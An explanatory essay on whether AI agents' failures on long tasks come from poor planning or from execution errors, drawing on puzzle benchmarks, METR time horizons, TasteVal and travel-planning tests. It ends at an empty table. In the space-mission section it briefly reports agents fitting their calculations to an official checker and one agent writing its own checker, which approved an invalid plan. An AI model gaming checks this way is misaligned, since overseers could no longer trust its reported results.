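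In a revised version of the paper, the Apple team responded to the suggestion that random sampling caused the collapse. A model normally picks each token with some randomness, so a long answer offers many chances for an unlucky choice. The team ran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off, and it failed at eight disks. With randomness on, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. Random sampling evidently did not cause the collapse, but execution errors remain possible because a model can be consistently wrong about a particular move.

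Their stronger reply concerned short puzzles. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, so a model that gets each move right 94% of the time would solve the puzzle about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong around the fourth move. Compounding errors cannot plausibly explain this, because the same model makes 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi.

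Lawsen had objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, N pairs can cross in a k-person boat if and only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple team used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more, so puzzles with six or more pairs were impossible. The original paper counted the models' answers to these as failures, and the revised version leaves them out. But puzzles with up to five pairs could be solved, and the early failures happened on those.

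These failures did not happen to every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, and it took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences work. The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty here. Having to find one of the few valid sequences mattered more, and that is a planning problem in the ordinary sense.

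### When the same step keeps failing

Errors need not accumulate if a system catches them along the way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system made a separate request for each move and repeated it until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. To have an even chance of completing that many moves without a mistake, a system must average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves.

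Voting works when mistakes are scattered at random, but *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that they often are not. It tested Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which red and blue checkers swap ends along a row with one empty space. The prompt contained the strategy, and the model saw only the current position and made one move. OpenAI's o4-mini got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, it failed more than half the time at a few positions. There it usually chose a sensible move but left out a checker when copying a long run of the same colour. Adding votes does not help at these positions, because the wrong answer gets the most votes.

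Whenever the model's answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then took a vote across the overlapping predictions. With 12 checkers a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56%, but increased the tokens used per solution from 1.3 million to 5.6 million. Lookahead helped here to catch copying errors, though it is normally used to prevent short-sighted choices.

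In Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, most of o4-mini's errors were wrong choices of move, even though the prompt included the strategy. These errors are hard to classify as planning or execution, because working out the next move from a supplied algorithm counts as execution, yet the model is still deciding what to do.

### What a supplied plan cannot show

The running-sum experiments show that a model can fail a long task even when its plan is correct. They cannot show that models plan well, because the researchers did the planning. A model could keep a perfect total for thousands of turns and still be unable to work out how to stack three blocks. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real work may allow several plans, and the choice among them affects the number and difficulty of the steps.

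Some known failures are the opposite of what the execution view predicts. The path-finding models of Bachmann and Nagarajan, and the small models that Belcamino and colleagues tested on unfamiliar domains, mostly made valid moves but followed bad plans. When a model has to produce the plan itself, someone has to examine the errors to tell whether a low score came from bad planning or bad execution.

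### Recovering from mistakes

The formula's second assumption, that one mistake ruins the task, is often false for agents, which can try again. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the length it can manage at even odds becomes roughly

H = ln(2) / ((1 − p)(1 − r))

Repairing half of all errors therefore helps as much as making half as many. At 99% step accuracy, either would raise the length from 69 steps to 138.

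Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents recover from their errors without help. In 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs, they found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of these, typically within two or three steps. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. At 99% step accuracy, the formula would give lengths of about 130 and 200 steps for those recovery rates.

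Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 18.0% for those that recovered from only some and 20.6% for those that recovered from none. These figures probably overstate the benefit of recovery, since an easy task makes both recovery and success more likely. Duan and colleagues also found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. A record of a mistake may help a model if it also includes the correction.

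Without an outside cue, a model may not correct an error. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a series of records and number each one. In ordinary runs it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added ten to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

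Small models may repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that once a failed tool call and its error message were in the record, models wrote exactly the same call in 19% of cases, compared with none beforehand. Most of the effect came from having the call in the text, and the error message made little difference.

Deleting mistakes from the record worked for the running sum, where the total exists only in the record. But an agent's mistakes may also have changed a file or a database, and editing the record does not undo those changes. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents that had saved a wrong value while filling in a schedule, such as a week of meals. They then altered the record and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

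The models got 66% of the next few entries right after a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. Rewriting the record as though the agent had saved the correct value lowered the score from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in the schedule. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the note also appeared to come from a different author and made it clear that work remained. But a second experiment had a similar result. When a database change had not gone through, models completed 28% of tasks if they saw a false success message and 45% if they saw a failure message.

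Developers can also try to train models to recover from mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into worked solutions and trained models to correct them. The models barely improved, and even when they caught an error of their own, they often made it again. The researchers attribute this to the artificial mistakes being different from the ones models actually make. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because a model practises on its own attempts, which may partly explain why the Qwen3 thinking models were immune to planted errors.

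*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, finds that self-correction without outside feedback is still unreliable. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which they are less able to find themselves. If so, r would fall as p rises, offsetting some of the gain from better step accuracy. The two Claude models studied by Duan and colleagues show the opposite trend, but they could see the results of their actions on the screen.

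## The case that planning separates toy agents from productive ones

An agent that carries out steps accurately and repairs its mistakes still has to decide which steps to take. Some agent developers think this planning ability separates agents that do useful work from those that only make impressive demonstrations.

A productive agent finishes long tasks without help and produces results someone would pay for, while a toy agent falls short on at least one of these three criteria. "Toy" and "productive" are loose terms, but anyone can observe how an agent does on each criterion.

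The three don't always go together. OpenAI's agents did long and useful work, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, a person had to step in at least once on more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a human four to eight hours. Standards for acceptable work also differ. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

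### Shallow and deep agents

Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, calls the two kinds "shallow" and "deep". Chase (2025), in *Deep Agents*, writes that agents with nothing more than the basic loop of model and tools can "fail to plan and act over longer, more complex tasks". His examples of deep agents include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. He says they add four things to the loop:

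- a long, detailed prompt, with instructions and examples for using the tools
- a planning tool, which in Claude Code is a to-do list
- sub-agents, to which the main agent can hand parts of the job
- a file system, where the agents keep notes and share work

Chase calls planning "a big component" of what makes deep agents better at long tasks. But he identified his four components (a to-do list for planning, the prompt, sub-agents and files) by looking at successful products that have all of them, so his comparison can't isolate the effect of the to-do list.

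Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, is more cautious. His *Agentic Design Patterns Part 4, Planning* (2024) describes planning as letting a model decide what sequence of steps to take. For example, a model asked to draw a girl in the same pose as a boy in a photograph might choose one tool to detect the pose and then another to draw the girl in it. Ng says that many agents don't need this, because their developers can fix the steps in advance. He also calls planning "a less mature technology" than tool use and says its results are hard to predict.

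In Ng's most striking story, his research agent's web search returned an error during a live demonstration. The agent switched to a Wikipedia tool he had forgotten giving it and finished the job. This is a good example of an agent coping without help, but it required no advance plan. An agent in a plain loop gets the error message before it chooses its next action, so it can change tools.

In *Real AI Agents Need Planning, Not Just Prompting* (2025), Yuval Belfer of the AI company AI21 Labs contrasts planning with ReAct, the common pattern in which an agent reasons, acts, looks at the result and repeats. Belfer says a ReAct agent chooses each step from the current state without considering the whole task. He proposes a planner and a separate "execution engine" that works out which steps depend on others, runs independent steps at the same time and balances speed against cost.

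In one of Belfer's examples, a system must write a piece of at most ten paragraphs in a formal tone, with favourable mentions of a brand. It produces several drafts, drops the weak ones, checks the rest against each requirement and repairs what fails. Belfer reports that this method improved instruction-following with three models, but he gives no scores. Extra drafts and checks could have produced much of that improvement by themselves. His practical advice is milder than his title, since he recommends that developers start with the simplest system that works and move to a planner only if a model with tools or a ReAct loop cannot do the job.

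### How a list that does nothing can steer an agent

Chase points out that Claude Code's to-do tool "doesn't do anything". A search tool fetches pages and an editing tool changes files, but the to-do tool only records a list the model has written and changes nothing outside the conversation.

The list can still affect what the agent does, because a language model chooses each action on the basis of the text in front of it. Suppose someone asks an agent to replace an old payment function throughout a shop's website and then update the instructions for staff. The agent might begin by writing this list:

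1. Find every page that uses the old function.
2. Replace it on each page.
3. Run the tests.
4. Update the staff instructions.

After the agent has edited thirty pages, thousands of lines of code and test results separate its next action from the original request. LangChain's earlier post *Planning for Agents* gives two reasons why choosing that action is difficult. The model has to consider a distant goal and then return to the immediate action, and the growing record can distract it. Each time the agent ticks off an item, it writes the list out again, so the unfinished items appear near the end of the record. The model is then more likely to go on to the staff instructions instead of stopping when the tests pass. Chase calls the list tool a "context engineering strategy to keep the agent on track".

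The tool can help an agent remember a plan, but the model still has to produce one. In the three-block problem, where C sits on A and the goal is A on B and B on C, a model might write "1. Put A on B. 2. Put B on C." The tool would store this list as readily as a good one, though the agent would have to take A off B again to finish. VAL would reject a plan with an impossible step, but an ordinary to-do tool checks nothing. A bad list could even do harm if the agent wrongly marks the staff instructions as done and later skips them because of that mark.

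A model can also plan without such a tool, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Corrêa and colleagues' tests. An agent's to-do list is therefore part of its scaffold and indicates little about how well its model plans.

### The same loop with a stronger model

Chase also provides the starting point for the rival view. He writes that "the core algorithm is actually the same" in deep and shallow agents. If so, agents may do more in 2026 than they did in 2023 mainly because the models running in the loop are better.

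LangChain partly expected this in an earlier post. It reported that developers often complained about agents' planning, and that most worked around the problem by doing the planning themselves. For example, AlphaCodium, a system for writing programs, has its steps fixed in code, so the model writes tests, then a solution, then more tests. LangChain described this as shifting responsibility for planning from the model to the engineers. It also predicted that models would take on more and more general reasoning, but that developers would still need to tell an agent what they wanted.

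In a small METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked with an AI model to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. Because the assignment was random, the model probably caused the difference. But every participant could plan the work for the model, so the result gives little idea of how well either model would have planned alone.

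More broadly, agents are completing more work, on measures that roughly match the three tests of a productive agent. METR measures the length of tasks agents can complete, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) most recently updated its series in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks unaided. For paid work, the Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 in a paper of that name, and its latest figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

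| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon, at 50% success | About 1 hour (March 2025) | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four human hours, finished unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index, best result | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

The freelance result is perhaps the most impressive, since a client's brief seldom lists every step. Anthropic reports about 21% for two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is roughly half of Fable 5.2's score. But these scores measure a model together with its scaffold, so a better scaffold could account for part of a gain.

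OpenAI's average also combines very different success rates. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so the mix may have changed between March and October. They had also already divided the work into pieces of a few hours, which is part of planning a research project.

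### What a time horizon measures

METR's figures need more explanation, because a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours. The hours are the time a skilled person would need. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR has people do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time t:

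p(t) = σ(a − b × ln t)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, a reflects how able the model is, and b reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, the time at which p(t) is one half, is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who needs dependable work.

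The trend in time horizons is better established than the lengths of the horizons. METR estimated in March 2025 that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The human times for long tasks have been particularly uncertain. METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the version of the test it released in January, and had estimated the rest.

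Models may also perform better on checkable tasks than on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's results with what OpenAI and Google report about their own work. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the projected figures from a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from the projection. Even so, with a gap this large, it is unsafe to assume that an employer could hand a model a job as long as its benchmark horizon.

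### Why rising scores don't isolate planning

Planning could easily have contributed to all three trends. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. Poor planning could explain this, but so could the accumulation of small errors that Sinha and colleagues described, equally well. By their formula, cutting the rate of uncorrected errors to one twenty-seventh would extend a one-hour horizon to about 27 hours, even if the plans did not improve.

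The same ambiguity affects success rates. Suppose an agent finds a workable plan for a share q of its tasks and carries out a workable plan successfully with probability e. If bad plans always fail, then

success rate = q × e

OpenAI's 23% could mean that agents planned well on 25% of tasks and executed 92% of those plans, or that they planned well on 92% and executed 25% of those plans. In either case, doubling the 25% would raise the result to 46%. If both rates had room to rise, increasing each by a factor of about 1.41 would also double the result. Better knowledge of the subject could raise both rates at once. To isolate planning, researchers have to hold execution fixed or run the same model with and without a planning step, as some studies of scaffolds have done.

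Individual successes are hard to interpret for the same reason. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes porting Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Porting the roughly 535,000 lines of Zig code took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. This was productive work by any of the three tests, although a person was involved throughout.

How strong the port is as evidence of planning depends on who divided up the work. Much of the division existed beforehand, because the old program defined what the new one had to do, and its files and functions were a ready list of parts to translate. But some decisions affect many files at once. Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about which part of a program controls each piece of memory, while Zig leaves more of this to the programmer. Someone therefore has to settle on a consistent approach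 before translating thousands of functions, and also choose an order in which each part can be tested.

If the engineer made those decisions, Claude was mostly executing a human plan, much as AlphaCodium's model follows steps that engineers wrote. If Claude made them and the engineer only approved the results, the port is strong evidence of planning by a model. The size of the program and the 11 days fit either case.

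### Choosing experiments while another agent runs them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, comes closest to testing only how well a model decides what to do, with execution held fixed. It splits each task between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then designs the next experiment. The Researcher cannot run experiments itself, so a model that writes excellent code gains no direct advantage.

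The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run had 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same Coder but chose experiments without AI help. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

Their main measure is how much less computing a model needs than the expert to reach a given score y:

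compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach y ÷ model's hours to reach y

The two runs seldom end with equal scores, so y is the lower of the two final scores. The run that ended with that score counts as having used all 40 hours. If the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03, and o1 scored 0.07, meaning the experts needed roughly 7% of o1's computing time to match its final result. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and then spent the remaining time adjusting its settings. Among recent models, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

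This is the best evidence for the planning view, if planning is understood broadly. Every model had the same Coder, so the 85-fold difference between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5 came mostly from what each model asked the Coder to do. Good decisions evidently matter a great deal, even when a capable agent does all the coding.

The result also supports the rival view, because the models didn't need a special planning component. Most ran in a ReAct loop, which Belfer contrasts with planning, and could keep notes. Dividing the roles didn't help much either. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it directed a separate Coder, a difference well within the margin of error, and working alone cost about half as much.

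A different change to the scaffold may have helped. Jaffe and Sherburn required Claude Opus 5.0 to keep working during an experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had ended. The model then often made numerical predictions of results beforehand and listed the conditions under which it would abandon a running experiment. That is much closer to planning than a loop that only reacts. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain. Multipliers on the benchmark have recently doubled every three months, and at that rate a developer could expect the same gain from about six weeks of progress in models.

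It is less clear that the models were looking further ahead. In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale, and random variation put the lowest achievable error at about 0.211. The best models had closed about half of the gap between the two. Prediction error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, while multipliers have grown rapidly since December 2025. Models could also choose better experiments because they know more about machine learning or interpret results more sensibly. TasteVal measures the choice of experiments separately from coding, but it doesn't isolate planning from the other abilities that go into a good choice.

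The experts kept some advantages. The strongest experts measured early how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Opus 5.5 leads mainly in speed. The quality of models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

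TasteVal also gives the Researcher a fixed problem and a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models sensibly built their own tests, but those tests sometimes predicted the real score poorly.

Models do worse when they have to judge which work is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot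 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A formal planning task supplies the goal, so a model could become very good at such tasks without getting better at judging which research is worth doing.

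## Whether models search or follow known procedures

Even when a task states its goal and rules exactly, a model's success on one kind of problem doesn't reliably predict its success on another. GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step elevator plan, but on its first attempts it solved at most 30% of a set of sliding-tile puzzles that never need more than 31 moves. This may be because some tasks can be solved by a fixed procedure that never takes a wrong turn, while others require search, which means trying a path and going back to try another when it fails.

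### A procedure for stacking blocks

Two stages are enough to solve any blocks task:

1. Take every tower apart from the top and put each block on the table.
2. Build the goal towers from the bottom up.

On the three-block problem, this produces the same six actions as the shortest plan. The Sussman anomaly is no obstacle here.

Suppose there are n blocks, standing in s towers at the start and g towers in the goal, where a single block on the table counts as a tower. Every block above the bottom of a tower takes two actions to bring down or put up, so the plan has

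L = 2(n − s) + 2(n − g)

steps. That can be wasteful. If ten blocks stand in one tower and the goal only swaps the top two, L is 36, but eight actions would do. A better version leaves a block alone if it and everything below it are already in place. Its plans are never more than twice the shortest length, because every other block has to move at least once and the procedure moves it at most twice.

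Finding the shortest plan is much harder, because blocks can obstruct one another and the planner has to work out which few to set aside on the table.

| Task | Complexity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Find any blocks plan | Polynomial time | The work grows modestly with the number of blocks |
| Find a shortest blocks plan | NP-hard | No known method is fast in every case |
| Solve a Sokoban puzzle | PSPACE-complete | As hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time |

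Sokoban has no equivalent of "put everything on the table", because one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. But these complexity classes describe how hard the worst cases become as tasks grow, so an individual Sokoban puzzle may still be trivial.

### Strategies in Gemini's reasoning

Corrêa and colleagues often found the two-stage procedure in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning on blocks tasks, with no attempt to keep useful parts of the existing towers. In other domains, they found a mix of domain-specific methods and general problem-solving techniques.

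This makes Gemini's lead over the classical planners on blocks less surprising, because the planners had to search for a plan while Gemini could apply a well-known method. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the plan can be checked independently against the formula. The simple procedure produces a plan with exactly L steps that puts every block on the table before stacking any.

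A plan made by following a known procedure is still a plan, and choosing a suitable procedure is a useful ability. But success of this kind is little evidence about tasks for which the model has learned no procedure. Gemini solved fewer Sokoban tasks than the planner Scorpion Maidu, which fits the view that models search less well than planners. But it also solved fewer elevator tasks, where weak search can't be the cause because passengers can be delivered in any order. Gemini may have made mistakes tracking where each passenger was, or reached its output limit.

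Small models can learn such procedures too. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) describes small transformers trained from scratch to carry out one instruction at a time. A program outside the model stored the instructions and showed the model only the current one, and the model wrote the actions and the next instruction. On blocks, the models learned the two-stage procedure. On the pancake puzzle, where a player sorts a stack by flipping some number of pancakes from the top, they learned to flip the largest unsorted pancake to the top and then flip it into place. The models solved more than 99% of new problems in both domains.

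The same design also carried out depth-first search in mazes, moving forward until it reached a dead end and then returning to the last junction with an untried path. Search can therefore be a procedure itself, but it depends on an accurate record of the current position and the paths already tried.

### Corridors with nothing to search

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly all the search from Sokoban. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player walks to the box and pushes it to the goal, so the solution is one direction repeated the right number of times.

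Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, in four orientations, with eight attempts at each. The models did fairly well on short corridors, got rapidly worse as the corridors got longer, and failed completely on long ones. The researchers place the limit at about 25 to 30 moves and suggest that it reflects a fundamental constraint on planning ahead.

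The researchers think the errors had a narrower cause, which is that the models miscounted the squares, shown in the prompt as rows of identical characters. Such errors would add up over a long corridor. A model with a 2% chance of miscounting at each square would solve about 60% of 25-square corridors and 13% of 100-square ones. GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at around 50 squares, perhaps because it had memorised something, as the researchers suspect, or because it tended to guess round numbers.

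A second experiment supports the miscounting explanation. GPT-5-mini described each corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner found the plan. The planner did any search needed and could not make an illegal move, but accuracy improved only modestly. Syntax errors occurred just 7 times in 320 runs. In many of the other failures, GPT-5-mini had described the wrong corridor, so the planner's solution was correct for that description but stopped short of the real goal.

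This strongly suggests that the models lost track of the state, but it is weak evidence of a general limit near 30 moves. GPT-5's long elevator plan came from a PDDL task, where every floor and passenger has its own name, so a model doesn't need to count identical symbols. How the prompt presents the puzzle matters, because GPT-5-mini did worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones even with the planner's help.

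Some failures are harder to attribute to counting. On long corridors, models often repeated the same action or line of reasoning until they reached their output limit. Sometimes a model's answer put the player on the goal square, as if it had walked through the box.

### The 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle, which involves little counting, has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three grid. The player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 of these puzzles, without tools, and accepted any valid solution. One prompt contained only the rules, another added three worked examples, and a third used the examples to demonstrate a simple search.

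When a model failed, it got up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid board of the previous attempt. Depending on the condition, the model got no feedback, an explanation of what had gone wrong, or that explanation plus the length of the shortest solution. In a separate test, a program listed the legal moves and the model gave one move at a time. The table shows each model's best score across the prompts and kinds of feedback.

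| Model | First attempt | After retries | One legal move at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On their first attempts, Gemini and Llama failed mostly by making illegal moves, which suggests that they had lost track of the board. Gemini and GPT-5-mini scored best when they retried without any comment on the error, so seeing the real board again and retrying evidently helped them at least as much as an explanation did.

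Schepanowski and Ling see the zeros in the last column as proof of weak planning, because the program now kept track of the board. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, which ended the run. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit. It made roughly 47 legal moves per puzzle, which brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places in total.

But this test also took away the models' memory. Each request showed only the current board and the previous move, so a model couldn't see the route it had planned or know which boards to avoid. It might find a way to solve the puzzle at each step, but a different way each time. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the puzzles with less help, so weak planning alone can't explain why it solved none in this test.

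The 8-puzzle can be solved with a known procedure, so it isn't a pure test of search either. Many people complete the top row, then the left column, and then rotate the last few tiles. A player who knows this method can work from the current board alone, though perhaps not always in 50 moves. The models did not apply it reliably, so their scores of zero may reflect a missing procedure as much as poor search. All four models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini's planning scores have risen considerably since then.

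### Shortest plans and better schedules

In its best condition, GPT-5-Thinking's successful 8-puzzle runs averaged 49 moves, when 21 would have been enough. Some of the extra moves probably came from failed attempts, because it had to continue from where they ended.

Most planning tests accept any valid plan, even one with unnecessary steps. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, but they write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in it. The researchers know of no method that guarantees a shortest plan using a language model alone.

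*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on a small scale with 120 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best basket. Choosing the cheapest items does not always give the lowest total, because a more expensive item may qualify for a coupon. GPT-5.2 chose the right basket 54.2% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 8.6% when it did not reason first.

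Space missions pose harder problems of the same kind. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AstroReason-Bench*, tested six language models as agents with simulation tools and the ability to write code. In one task, the agent had to divide antenna time among spacecraft missions that asked for more than the network could provide. If U_m is the share of its requested time that mission m did not get, and there are M missions, the score is

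U = √((U₁² + … + U_M²) / M)

and lower is better. Simple scheduling rules scored 0.87 to 0.89, and the agents 0.53 to 0.59. A program trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.32 and a specialised optimiser 0.30. All six agents had a worst-case score of 1, which means that a mission received no time at all. The comparison favours the optimiser, which needed about 20 hours of computing in earlier work, while the agents had two hours per case. Still, the agents' results look like those of a limited search that finds acceptable schedules and misses better ones.

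Agents did better in a revised version of the study, renamed AstroAgentBench, which used newer models and seven kinds of task. The best agents matched or beat the reference solvers on several of these tasks, though the researchers don't claim that those solvers find the best possible plans. In the successful runs that Wang, Chen and colleagues examined, the agents often wrote a solver for the particular case, ran its plans through the official checker and corrected the solver. One agent's plan pointed a camera at 30.041 degrees when the limit was 30, and the agent adjusted its orbit calculations to match the checker's.

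In these runs, most of the search took place inside programs the agents wrote. The results therefore show that agents can turn a problem into a form a program can solve, but they give little evidence of how well a model searches in its own reasoning. Failures often came from misunderstanding the task. In one run, the agent wrote its own checker, which approved a plan that the official checker rejected. Across 175 runs, 12.6% ended with an invalid plan and another 9.1% with a valid plan that scored zero.

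### Travel plans

Travel planning combines many easy requirements. According to *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-4-Turbo met all the requirements on only 0.6% of trips in TravelPlanner, an early benchmark. Scores on newer, different tests are much higher, but the best agents still fail on more than half of the trips.

In DeepPlanning's travel tasks, an agent looks up trains, hotels, restaurants and sights, then writes a schedule timed to the minute. GPT-5.2 did best, with 35.0% of its plans fully correct. It met 88.5% of the common-sense requirements and, in 83.3% of cases, satisfied all of the traveller's stated wishes. Zhang and colleagues infer from the gap between these two scores and the 35.0% that agents struggle to combine correct parts into a coherent whole.

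The gap does not require any special difficulty with combining parts. If failures in the eight groups and on the traveller's wishes were independent, the share of perfect plans would be at most about

0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 0.31

which is slightly lower than the actual 35%. Ordinary mistakes, spread over nine requirements, are enough to produce it. There is better evidence of weak search in the researchers' error analysis, which found that agents seldom checked a whole plan for consistency or went back to change an earlier choice. The agents also skipped some necessary lookups and overlooked facts that the traveller had not mentioned, such as a sight being closed that day.

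Qi and colleagues tested 15 agents on 533 trips that had a solution and 267 that did not. GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable trips, while the median agent did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 was good at the parts that most resemble formal planning. Its travel times between stops were feasible on 86.7% of trips, and it correctly identified why 97.0% of the unsolvable trips were impossible.

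Its main weakness was handling needs that the traveller implied but did not state, where it failed 53.7% of the time. For instance, a request that mentioned children might require particular facilities at the hotel. The agent either did not work out what the traveller would want or had a different idea of it from the benchmark's designers, so these failures don't look like the result of bad search, a missing procedure or a lost state.

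*Trip+* (2026), which has travellers change their requests during a conversation, found a similar contrast. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the most feasible plans but scored lower on softer preferences. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after all three studies, so the best scores may now be higher.

### A test to separate the explanations

A low score on a single puzzle can't show whether a model lacked a procedure, searched badly or lost track of the state. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking a model to find its way through a building. Every room would have its own name, so the model wouldn't need to count, and every version would require the same number of moves. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

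| Version | Model relies on known procedures | Model searches badly | Model loses track of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
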